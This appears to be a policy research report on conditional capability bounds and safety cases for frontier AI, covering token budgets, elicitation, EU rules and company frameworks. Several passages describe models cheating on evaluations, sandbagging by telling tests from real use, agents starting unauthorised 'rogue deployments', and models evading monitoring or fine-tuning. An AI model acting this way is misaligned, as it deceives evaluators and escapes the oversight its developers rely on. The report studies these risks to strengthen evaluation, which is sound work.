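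The outcome for OpenAI is harder to judge. METR had moved to a larger set of tasks, so its later results are not directly comparable with the forecast, and as of May 2026 it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating:

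| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement and gave no new end date. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, citing other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

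METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An evaluator who sets a bound at 20 hours therefore cannot use those tasks to tell when a model exceeds it. The evaluator needs longer tasks before the forecast reaches that range.

Forecasts of hacking ability have also become outdated quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on its hacking exercises doubled every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted. A bound on future models that left room for the horizon to grow fourfold, or two doublings, would last 16 months on the first estimate but only about nine on the second. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by a METR researcher, likewise describes forecasts about software engineering from mid-January 2026 that looked much too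 conservative a month later.

These errors were all in the same direction, which is a reason to choose shorter validity periods than the trend suggests. They are weaker evidence about bounds on one fixed model, because that model doesn't improve when its developer trains a successor.

### Keeping a safety case up to date

METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each company as a whole at intervals, rather than one model at a time. The first assessment covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and applied to the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but did not have the means to make one highly robust.

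METR expected that second finding to weaken substantially in the coming months. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round from August to October 2026, so more than four months passed between the two periods. A company relying on the first assessment in July would have been using a result METR already expected to be out of date.

A continuously updated safety case, also called a dynamic safety case, is meant to close such gaps. The developer links each assumption to something it can monitor and decides in advance what change will require a new test. For the $1,000 example, with a one-year validity period and a test at a billion tokens, the links might look like this:

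| Assumption | What the developer monitors | Invented trigger for a new test |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys at most a billion tokens | Price of running the model | Less than $1 per million tokens |
| Public scaffolds are no better than the test team's | Results of new scaffolds on similar harmless tasks | A score above the test team's |
| Available checkers accept at least one wrong answer in a thousand | Error rates of newly released models | A lower error rate |
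| Attackers cannot fine-tune the model | Access records and security reports | Any suspected leak of the weights |

A price trigger can work automatically, but the others require people to find new methods and try them. The developer also has to decide what to do between the trigger and the new test result. If it leaves access unchanged for a month while it tests, users can exceed the bound during that month. It could instead restrict the riskiest uses as soon as a trigger occurs, but some triggers would be false alarms. Even then, monitoring would miss a scaffold that an attacker built in private, so the developer would still need a margin above the measured score and a fixed date for the next full test.

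## What do company frameworks and laws require developers to state?

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers comes closest to requiring them to state the limits on compute, tools, fine-tuning and time under which they tested a model. Developers that sign it must tell the EU's regulator how they tested a model for dangerous capabilities and what would make their conclusions out of date. But the code sets no minimum token budget or number of attempts, and the public gets at most a summary. Company frameworks are vaguer, and the main legal thresholds for which models need this scrutiny are based only on training compute.

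### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest account to date of how the EU expects these developers to test their models. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and other companies that offer such models in the EU have to show compliance in some other way. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, the Chinese companies whose open-weights models did well in government hacking tests.

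The Code's appendix on elicitation requires "state-of-the-art" techniques that minimise the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. Its examples are adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, and using fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Because these are only examples, a signatory could leave one out if its other methods were good enough.

Two requirements are firmer. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under assessment. They must also test the model as people will use it, including with its likely scaffolds and tools. If the developer knows that customers already connect similar models to some tool, and can't rule out the same use of its own model, the tests must include that tool.

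Matching the misuser is the same idea as using a test team to stand in for an attacker, so the required token budget depends on who the attacker is. But the developer writes the misuse scenarios, so a developer that imagines only poorly funded attackers can justify a small budget.

Under the Code, testers also need enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. The Code's example of adequate time is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

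Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report. In it, the developer must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also explain how the testers elicited the model's abilities, what resources they had and what safety margin it applied. The margin must allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. A developer that did all this thoroughly would have written down most of a declared envelope. In the earlier example of an attacker with $1,000, it could state that its conclusion would no longer hold if the price fell below $1 per million tokens.

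Developers must update the report if such a condition occurs. Other grounds for an update include further training, new tools, an increase in inference compute and better evaluation methods. A developer that makes the change deliberately must reassess the risks before offering the changed model. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so, during which users may already be exceeding the bound. For a company's most capable models, the Code also requires an update every six months, unless the model's abilities and affordances have not changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

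A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed is exempt from the six-monthly updates and from testing by outside evaluators. To qualify, it must score no higher than the older model on lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. This exemption looks risky for models that make good use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often gain more from large token budgets, so two models could score the same on a lightweight benchmark but differ a lot at 50 million tokens. A developer that had never run the larger test would not know of the difference, so the newer model could still qualify.

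### What the companies promise

Companies usually promise in their safety policies to elicit a model's full abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this promise and timetables for evaluation among the policies' shared features. The policies differ in how much an outsider could check.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the first version, from 2023, included rules to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a requirement to match the efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further research might raise a model's performance. It also stopped requiring a full assessment every three months and would instead reassess after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better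 methods) or six months of accumulated improvements made after the initial training.

Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date, and that the science was not mature enough to say how large the buffer should be. The three-month schedule had also pushed its teams towards frequent tests rather than better ones. These complaints are reasonable, but the change made the policy harder to check, because an outsider can find out whether a company spent 1% of its compute on elicitation but would struggle to find out whether it matched an unnamed adversary.

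Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, from July, has no elicitation standard, token budget or numerical margin. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its evaluations, its safeguards and its view of the overall risk. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic deals with legal requirements in other documents, so it must still meet its EU Code commitments despite the gaps in this policy.

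The policy does describe the actors. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five of the staff's cost. A model that could do the work at 50 times the staff's cost would not qualify. If the price of running it fell fourfold a year, it would qualify about 20 months later with no change to its weights. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as met if AI dramatically accelerated progress by some other route.

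OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its own policy, and its overlapping *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU Code. Both treat a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and ailabwatch quotes the relevant line from the *Preparedness Framework* in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also promises "appropriate safety margins" and a record of the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold.

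OpenAI's example of a margin is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule that out, as it did with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. This is a good rule, but applying it requires judging when enough testing has been done to rule out a crossing. OpenAI writes that some evaluations can help rule one out, even though it regards each elicitation as a lower bound on capability. These two statements are compatible only if the margin covers whatever capability later elicitation could add, and the framework does not specify the margin's size.

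Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had reached version 3.0 by September 2025, according to *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Google DeepMind ties each threshold to a test score. This is easy to apply, but a score of 40% with one million tokens could easily become 60% with fifty million, so the company has to set the token budget along with the score.

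The table compares the conditions in the EU Code with those in Anthropic's policy and in the risk assessment rules of OpenAI's governance framework.

| Condition | EU Code | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | Enough for long runs, no figure | None stated | None stated |
| Attempts | Enough compute for parallel runs and repeats, no figure | None stated | None stated |
| Tools and scaffold | Match expected use | None stated | Top hacking tier includes a model with added tools |
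| Fine-tuning | Given as an example of elicitation | None stated | None stated |
| Actor | Match the relevant misusers | From people with basic training to well-funded teams | From novices with basic training to experts |
| Safety margin | Must allow for under-elicitation, no figure | No figure | "Appropriate", no figure |
| Reassessment | After material changes, and every six months for top models, with exceptions | Risk Report every three to six months | Before deployment, and possibly at other times |

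The treatment of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) also varies. The EU Code requires signatories to minimise the risk of it during testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed it only as a research category, which covered abilities that could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for regular tracking.

### What system cards declare

Developers could report the missing numbers in their system cards. The 2025 cards that Wei and colleagues surveyed reported 12 attempts for o3 and o4-mini and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below its High level in every category it tracked. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared later 2025 models with the EU Code's elicitation appendix. It found flexible token limits in some hacking tests and pass@5 results in some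 tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

These attempt counts make scores hard to compare. If a model succeeds at a task on 1% of independent attempts, it has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, 11% in 12 and 26% in 30. Without the attempt counts, a reader might think these percentages came from three different models.

OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that further elicitation could bring out more capability than its testers saw, and the warning includes most of the right conditions. To turn it into a bound, a reader would need to know how far the testers went with each condition and whether the last increase in effort still raised the score.

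OpenAI's August 2025 account of gpt-oss is a better example of disclosure, although gpt-oss was a weaker system. OpenAI stated its choices of attacker budget, fine-tuning and tools, so outsiders can disagree with them. The company had a particular reason to be thorough because it was about to publish the model's weights.

A token budget alone does not describe a test. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues also capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per model call and did not count the tokens their judge models used. Another laboratory could use the same total budget with a different cap and get different scores. The scoring rule can matter even more, as it did when METR had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

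### Why legal thresholds leave out inference

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk and so needs the kind of testing described above. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. In its governance framework, OpenAI explains to California how it assesses catastrophic risks.

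Lawmakers had practical reasons to count training compute. A developer can estimate it before release, and it is the same for every user. Inference compute varies between users and grows for as long as people use the model.

Adding one attacker's inference compute to the training total would not help either. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs roughly 200 billion operations per token, so an attempt with 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, or 0.0002% of the EU threshold. Yet 100 million tokens were enough for some models to complete *The Last Ones*.

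Toby Ord argued in 2025 that inference scaling weakens training-compute thresholds in two ways, and Ruiloba Portilla restates both. First, if extra inference adds capability more cheaply than extra training does, a developer can keep its training run below the threshold and spend the money on inference instead. In the most worrying version, a model trained with 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 10^27. Second, a developer could use a lot of inference to produce high-quality answers, train a new model of similar size on them, and repeat. Each new model would start from the level its predecessor reached only with heavy inference.

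In response to the first argument, Ruiloba Portilla argues that training compute still limits what inference can add. If replacing each tenfold increase in training compute takes 14 to 25 times as many inference tokens, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla expects the gains to plateau well before that.

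This answers the extreme version of Ord's worry well. It is less reassuring about a model just below a threshold, because an attacker could afford 14 to 25 times as many tokens for a single attack. The evidence for a plateau is also much weaker for hacking than for short questions.

Ruiloba Portilla takes the second argument more seriously, though the evidence for it is indirect. Developers increasingly train small models on more data than is optimal for training alone, because small models are cheaper to run. Models have shrunk by about half every 15 months relative to the optimal size for their training compute. Smaller models and falling prices make it cheap to generate training data, but this does not show that any company has built the self-improving loop Ord describes. The EU is partly prepared for such a loop, because the AI Act's recitals count generating synthetic data towards a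 model's training compute. A regulator would still have to find out how much of a company's inference went into making that data.

How much gains from inference weaken a training compute threshold depends on what the threshold is used for. Ruiloba Portilla examined an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Its threshold is the main limit on capability, so gains from inference undermine it directly. In the EU, the threshold mostly determines which developers have to test their models. Once a model is above it, the Code already treats an increase in inference compute as a reason to reassess the model.

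The gap in the EU is therefore among models below the threshold, and it could grow. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggest raising the threshold or adding criteria based on capability. Raising the threshold would exempt many harmless models, but also some that could become dangerous with a large token budget. The Commission can designate such a model individually, if it knows what the model can do. A capability criterion would be more direct if the law also fixed the budget and tools for measuring capability.

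### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Audit cards, which researchers proposed in 2025, would report in a standard format who carried out an evaluation, what it covered, what access and resources the evaluators had, and who reviewed the work. They would complement Barnett and Thiergart's proposal in *Declare and Justify* that developers be required to publish and defend their assumptions. For example, if an audit card showed that testers had two weeks and no fine-tuning access, the developer would have to justify assuming that attackers could do no better than the testers.

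Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators state what kind of user a test represents, and whether the result applies to one trial or to someone who asks the same question in hundreds of ways. It also recommends that they report the model version, any settings that could affect the result, and their relationship with the developer. The post is part of a series from an international network of government institutes.

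They should also report statistical uncertainty. In the institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 by another model does not establish that the other model is better. For a capability bound, the top of the interval matters most. However, the interval covers only random variation in which questions were chosen, not what the model might have scored with more tokens or a better scaffold.

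McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report a capability curve instead of a score at one budget, state the rest of the test procedure, and compare generations of models over the same range of compute. They consider the high end of the curve useful because it indicates what a well-funded attacker could do, and the low end because it indicates how many people could do it. If two models both score 50% at 100 million tokens, but one scores 40% at a million, that model's capability is within reach of far more attackers.

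Of these proposals, the curve would add the most information to a bound. It lets readers look up the score at the budget they care about and see whether scores were still rising when the test stopped. But it covers only one of the limits, and producing a separate curve for each scaffold and fine-tuned version would soon multiply the work.

### Expense and the risk of helping attackers

A company that can afford to train a leading model can afford the computing for such curves, at least for hacking. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of the 71 exercises that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,600, and doing this for eight combinations of scaffold and weights would cost less than $30,000. The same runs also provide the results for smaller budgets, at no extra cost.

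Time and skilled staff are scarcer. Staff have to build the scaffolds, prepare the fine-tuning data and check the records for cheating. One MirrorCode run took 19 days, so evaluators with the EU Code's 20 business days could complete one such run but not fix a fault and repeat it. Anthropic's experience with three-month assessments suggests that more frequent reporting can lead to worse tests. Small companies would find all this harder, and the Code lets them report in less detail.

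Developers may also design their tests around a fixed reporting format. If a regulator required results at 10 million tokens, a company could tune its model to look safe at that budget and have little reason to test at larger ones. The Canadian post warns in general terms that overly rigid standards encourage gaming. A fixed budget would be easier to game than a requirement to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving, or to report that it was still improving.

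Publishing the budget could also help attackers. Someone whose attack has failed at 10 million tokens might give up, but not after reading that the same model usually succeeds at 60 million. Secrecy probably does little to prevent hacking, because an attacker can find out by spending a few more dollars. A published budget is more useful to someone planning an attack that is expensive or hard to repeat, such as making a biological weapon, because they can use it to judge whether the attempt is worth starting.

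Reporting a failure is less dangerous than publishing a curve that shows success on a dangerous task. A report that a model failed with 100 million tokens, a given set of tools and no fine-tuning may suggest trying more, but it doesn't assure readers that more will work, as the curve would. Developers could therefore publish the full conditions behind each claim of inability, along with curves for harmless tasks of similar difficulty, and keep the curves for dangerous tasks confidential.

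Existing arrangements already allow some readers to receive more detail than others. The Canadian institute recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. Under the EU Code, the AI Office normally receives the full Model Report. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and discloses where it has redacted the public version. It requires outside review when a report covers a model that has reached the company's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the risk themselves. For other redacted reports, outside review is optional unless the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, so the public may have to accept a bound whose conditions only Anthropic has checked.

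## Can a safety case rest on a conditional bound?

A conditional bound can support a safety case for a hosted model against attackers with modest resources, if the developer tests the model using resources well beyond theirs and retests when conditions change. It gives much less support once the weights are public. It also doesn't cover a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

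### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk, even with no safeguards. It breaks that claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for a test result or a document to support. It also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

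The developer starts with risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues recommend covering at least the attacks that require the least ability, because an AI model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones.

The developer then chooses proxy tasks, safe exercises that resemble the attack, and measures how well people do on them. In the example, the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Finally, the developer runs the tests and argues that its testers elicited enough of the model's capability. Goemans and colleagues say that sophisticated attackers call for more elicitation than unsophisticated ones, but they don't give the figures for tokens, attempts or money that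 a conditional bound supplies.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a hosted model and worries that someone with no security experience could use it to break into a small water company's network. It builds 60 different simulated networks of this kind and pays cybersecurity apprentices to attack them without AI. They get into six, or 10%. The developer claims that a non-expert using the model will get into fewer than 10% of such networks, under these conditions:

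| Condition | Declared limit |
|---|---|
| Actor | One person who can program but has no security experience |
| Money | $1,000 per network for using the model |
| Tokens per attempt | 100 million, which cost $100 at the current price |
| Attempts | 10 per network, because more would probably alert its owner |
| Tools | A command line, public security software and internet access |
| Fine-tuning access | None |
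| Working time | Two weeks per network |
| Validity period | Six months |

For the bound to support a decision to release the model, the developer has to defend six claims:

- **Actor:** Real attackers of this kind have no more skill, money or time than the table allows.
- **Task:** Anyone who could break into the real networks could also break into the simulated ones.
- **Result:** The model failed on the simulated networks, even with a larger budget.
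- **Margin:** The larger budget makes up for any better methods that attackers might find within six months.
- **Enforcement:** Users cannot fine-tune the model or get hold of its weights.
- **Response:** The developer will notice changes that weaken the case and act on them in time.

To support the result claim, the developer gives experienced security engineers a version of the model that doesn't refuse and lets them fine-tune it. Each attempt can use 1 billion tokens, ten times the declared limit. The engineers can build scaffolds, write prompts and restart stuck runs, but they can't carry out any of the attack themselves, because a success would then reflect their own skill. Nobody defends the simulated networks, which also favours the model.

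If the team gets into none of the 60 networks, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate on similar networks, using the team's methods, is below about 5%. The gap between 5% and 10% is less certain than it looks, because six successes in 60 are compatible with a true rate for apprentices of anywhere from about 4% to 20%.

The developer should also report how far the model got at each budget. If each attack has ten stages, the results might look like this:

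| Tokens per attempt | Cost of ten attempts | Networks fully breached | Average stages completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $1,000 | 0 of 60 | 3.2 |
| 300 million | $3,000 | 0 of 60 | 3.9 |
| 1 billion | $10,000 | 0 of 60 | 4.1 |

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) considers claims about budgets most credible when researchers work out from completed runs what a lower limit would have cut off, as the developer could do here. It plots results against money as well as tokens. Success on the Cybench hacking exercises rose with spending, but on a defensive benchmark the most expensive runs did not necessarily score highest. A developer therefore can't assume that a curve from one kind of security work applies to another.

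### How large should the margin be?

The tenfold budget has to cover everything that could strengthen the attacker during the six months. If the price of running the model falls fourfold a year, $1,000 will buy twice as many tokens by the end. That leaves a factor of five for better scaffolds and other new methods.

A factor of five would cover many improvements, but not the most extreme scaffold changes Gundlach and colleagues found, which cut costs about 100-fold. Extra tokens are also a poor substitute for a tool the test team doesn't have. In their 2024 paper on safety cases, Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin by difficulty instead, using easier versions of the dangerous task. In the example, the model completes about four of the ten stages. If it regularly completed nine, the same 60 failures would be much less reassuring, because one new idea might be enough for a full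 breach.

There is no consensus on how large a margin should be. Shah and colleagues describe buffers that developers set in effective compute or in months, and they call the right amount of elicitation an open question. They think it is probably too conservative for testers to put in more effort than an attacker would. That may be true for a quick decision about whether to add safeguards, but when a bound has to hold for six months, testers who only match today's attacker leave no room for methods to improve in that time.

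The developer could use past models to choose a margin. For each model, it could take harmless tasks of similar difficulty and compare its own best score at release with the best score anyone had achieved with that model six months later. The largest gain would be a sensible minimum for the margin. This margin would not cover an unprecedented improvement, but outsiders could check it.

### Showing that the limits hold

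The developer can support the enforcement claim by refusing fine-tuning and having outsiders test the security of the weights. Money is harder to limit, because the developer cannot see how much a customer has, and a richer attacker could open several accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a useful test for a similar problem. A separate team tries to get around identity checks and account bans, and the developer uses the results to estimate how long these measures delay an attacker.

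For the response claim, the developer lists in advance the events that void the bound:

- The price falls below 50 cents per million tokens.
- Someone publishes a scaffold that does similar harmless work with less than a fifth of the tokens.
- The developer starts offering fine-tuning or adds a powerful new tool.
- The weights may have leaked.
- A non-expert breaks into a real network of this kind using the model.

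A list like this is useful only if the developer acts on it. Goemans and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model, and that attacks may cause harm before anyone notices them.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculate how such doubts affect confidence in a safety case. They expand one part of the template, in which the developer has one day to detect a new kind of attack, five days to revise the safety case and one day to take the model offline. For illustration, they assume 60% confidence in the detection, 90% in the revision and 80% in the shutdown. Once they include the assumptions that connect these steps, confidence in the whole timetable is only 20%. To reach 95%, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts.

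If the six claims in the water company example were independent and the developer were 95% confident in each, its confidence in the whole argument would be about 74%. This figure can be misleading, because real claims often depend on one another, and splitting one doubtful claim into two can lower the figure without weakening the argument. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest claim, which here is probably the one about the margin.

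### What would break the argument

**The curve is still rising.** If the average at 1 billion tokens were 5.0 stages instead of 4.1, the result claim would still hold, because the team still failed with ten times the attacker's budget. The margin claim would be weaker, since a scaffold that made each token more than ten times as effective might take the model well beyond the performance the team saw. If the developer had tested only up to 100 million tokens and the curve were rising there, it would have no margin, and a small price cut could make the bound false.

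If the developer publishes the weights, the enforcement and response claims fail on the day of release. The test results are still accurate, but the conditions in the table no longer limit anyone. Goemans and colleagues note that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight and a more future-proof approach to risk. The developer would have to write a new case that allows fine-tuning, assumes better-resourced attackers and has no end date.

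**A better scaffold appears.** The margin covers a scaffold that does the same work with a third of the tokens. The margin claim fails if the scaffold needs only a twentieth, or if it solves tasks that the test team's scaffold failed at every budget. The developer can then restrict hacking work while it repeats the test, provided the weights are secure.

### Objections to resting a case on a bound

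A developer can get a reassuring bound by assuming a weak attacker. With $100 instead of $1,000, the non-expert in the example would have 10 million tokens per attempt and might hardly get past the first stage. The bound would be true but useless. Goemans and colleagues have a similar worry about evaluators who pick tasks the model does badly on. Barrett and colleagues point out that this can happen without dishonesty, because people who want to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

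*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run tests, as medical researchers register their planned analysis before a trial. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would stop a developer from switching to a weaker attacker after seeing bad results, but not from choosing a weak one at the start.

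Someone with the opposite motive therefore has to challenge the choice. Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing critics, first inside the company and then outside it, whose job is to find flaws. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. For a capability bound, the critics should be able to change the attacker's budget and have the test repeated.

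Even an honest choice of attacker is partly a guess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* still gave the company that had not specified its attackers' resources 75% for matching its elicitation to them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a novice who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on an attack. If that person spent $30,000 on ten attempts in the water company example, each attempt could use 3 billion tokens, three times the largest budget the test team tried. The developer would have no direct evidence about this attacker, but because it published its test limits, an outsider can see the gap and ask for a larger test.

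Larger tests soon become expensive. At the customer price, the example's 60 series of ten attempts would cost up to $600,000. Covering the $30,000 novice with the same tenfold margin would cost up to $18 million. The developer would pay less than this for its own computing, and could start with small budgets and stop early if the model succeeded too often. It could also use 30 networks instead of 60, but 30 failures would only show that the success rate is below about 10%, leaving no margin. A developer that can't afford the test needs to make a smaller claim or treat the model as capable of the attack.

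The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that AI safety cases rely mostly on tests of the finished system and include too little about how its developer built it. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. They also criticise Goemans and colleagues for citing evidence that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack without arguing why that evidence is enough. They warn that a badly made safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision.

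This criticism also applies to the water company example, because the sixty failures are weaker evidence if the developer doesn't know what caused them. The argument would be stronger if the developer had also removed hacking material from the training data, or could explain why the model gets stuck after the fourth stage.

### When the model itself might cause the harm

Comparing testers with attackers works for misuse, but not for a misaligned model acting on its own. Specialists may be far better than a lone attacker at getting a model to hack and still miss a method that the model would use without being told. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers would have to get close to the model's true limit, and that it is currently unclear how a developer could justify claiming that they had.

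The declared limits may not fit this danger either. A budget of $1,000 and ten attempts describes a customer's use of the model. A model working inside its developer's company might have internal tools, months to work and far more tokens, so the developer would need a separate set of limits for it.

Deliberate underperformance could undermine the misuse case as well. If a model could distinguish tests from real use and hacked badly only in tests, an unskilled user could get more from it than the best test team. Goemans and colleagues consider deliberate underperformance less relevant to misuse, and in 2024 they thought the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of it, but models are much more capable now.

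A developer could argue that its model is probably not underperforming. It might show that the model cannot plan to underperform, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it doesn't fail easy tasks while solving harder ones. The first argument becomes harder to believe as models improve.

Otherwise, the developer has to argue that fine-tuning would have removed any underperformance. Clymer and colleagues' 2024 paper makes the reliability of fine-tuning a separate claim in an inability argument, and warns that researchers do not understand its assumptions well. The argument needs at least three things to be true:

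- **The model also underperforms during training.** Suppose it holds back only on tasks that involve switching off its developer's monitoring. If no training example involves monitoring, training has nothing to correct.
- **Training penalises the underperformance.** The examples or grades have to reward work as good as the model's best. Barnett and Thiergart note that this fails for superhuman abilities. Nobody can write an example of exploiting a kind of flaw that no human has found.
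- **The penalty works.** Training may fail if the examples are too few or too similar. Clymer and colleagues also mention the possibility that a sufficiently advanced model could resist being changed.

Experiments on models trained to underperform give some support to the last assumption, because a single correct example was sometimes enough to restore full performance. They provide less evidence about the other two, since the researchers knew which tasks the models were failing and had correct answers to train on.

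To quantify this doubt, Barrett and colleagues asked 50 simulated experts, all instances of the small model GPT-4o-mini, how likely each defeater in the template was to hold. The average was 19% for the defeater that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, compared with 62% to 73% for the others. This is weak evidence, because answers from 50 copies of one model aren't independent. Even if the 19% were accurate, that much doubt about one claim would be far too large for a case meant to give 95% confidence overall.

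### Alternatives to inability arguments

If a model already has the dangerous ability, the developer can argue that safeguards make the ability too hard to use. In the safety case that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe, a test team tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer then estimates how many people would spend that much time and how much more harm they would do than if the model had not been released. The team keeps looking for weaknesses after release. If the estimated risk starts rising towards the limit, the developer has to bring it down within a fixed time (the paper uses one month as a placeholder).

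This kind of case replaces a bound on what the model can do with an estimate of the effort needed to evade its safeguards, but it still depends on a declared attacker and on testers who are better than that attacker. The developer has the advantage of being able to improve the safeguards after release, but loses them if the weights leak. Shah and colleagues add that testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research.

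For misaligned models, developers can use control arguments, which rely on restrictions such as monitoring. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues rated how well arguments scale to more capable systems, and they rated control arguments moderate to strong and the main kind of inability argument weak. Testers who attack the restrictions know how they work and can try repeatedly, which the model may not be able to do.

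Control arguments still need an upper bound, in this case on the model's ability to evade the restrictions. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that such bounds will become hard to justify as systems approach the level of human experts. Developers would then have to show that a system is trustworthy, meaning that it could cause the harm but reliably won't. Clymer and colleagues think a cautious argument of this kind for advanced systems will probably require fundamental research advances.

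The remaining option is to stop making inability claims. Barnett and Thiergart would require this of developers who cannot justify their assumptions, but would still require those developers to run the tests. Companies may soon have little choice but to stop making these claims about their strongest models. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

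Refusing all inability claims would be excessive for weaker models. Clymer and colleagues point to GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and its developer shouldn't need elaborate safeguards to keep it available. The choice is harder for a model close to a threshold. The developer in the earlier example could spend $600,000 on testing, or assume the model can carry out the attack and spend the money on safeguards. If prices and scaffolds are changing so fast that the test would be outdated within a few months, the safeguards are probably the better investment.
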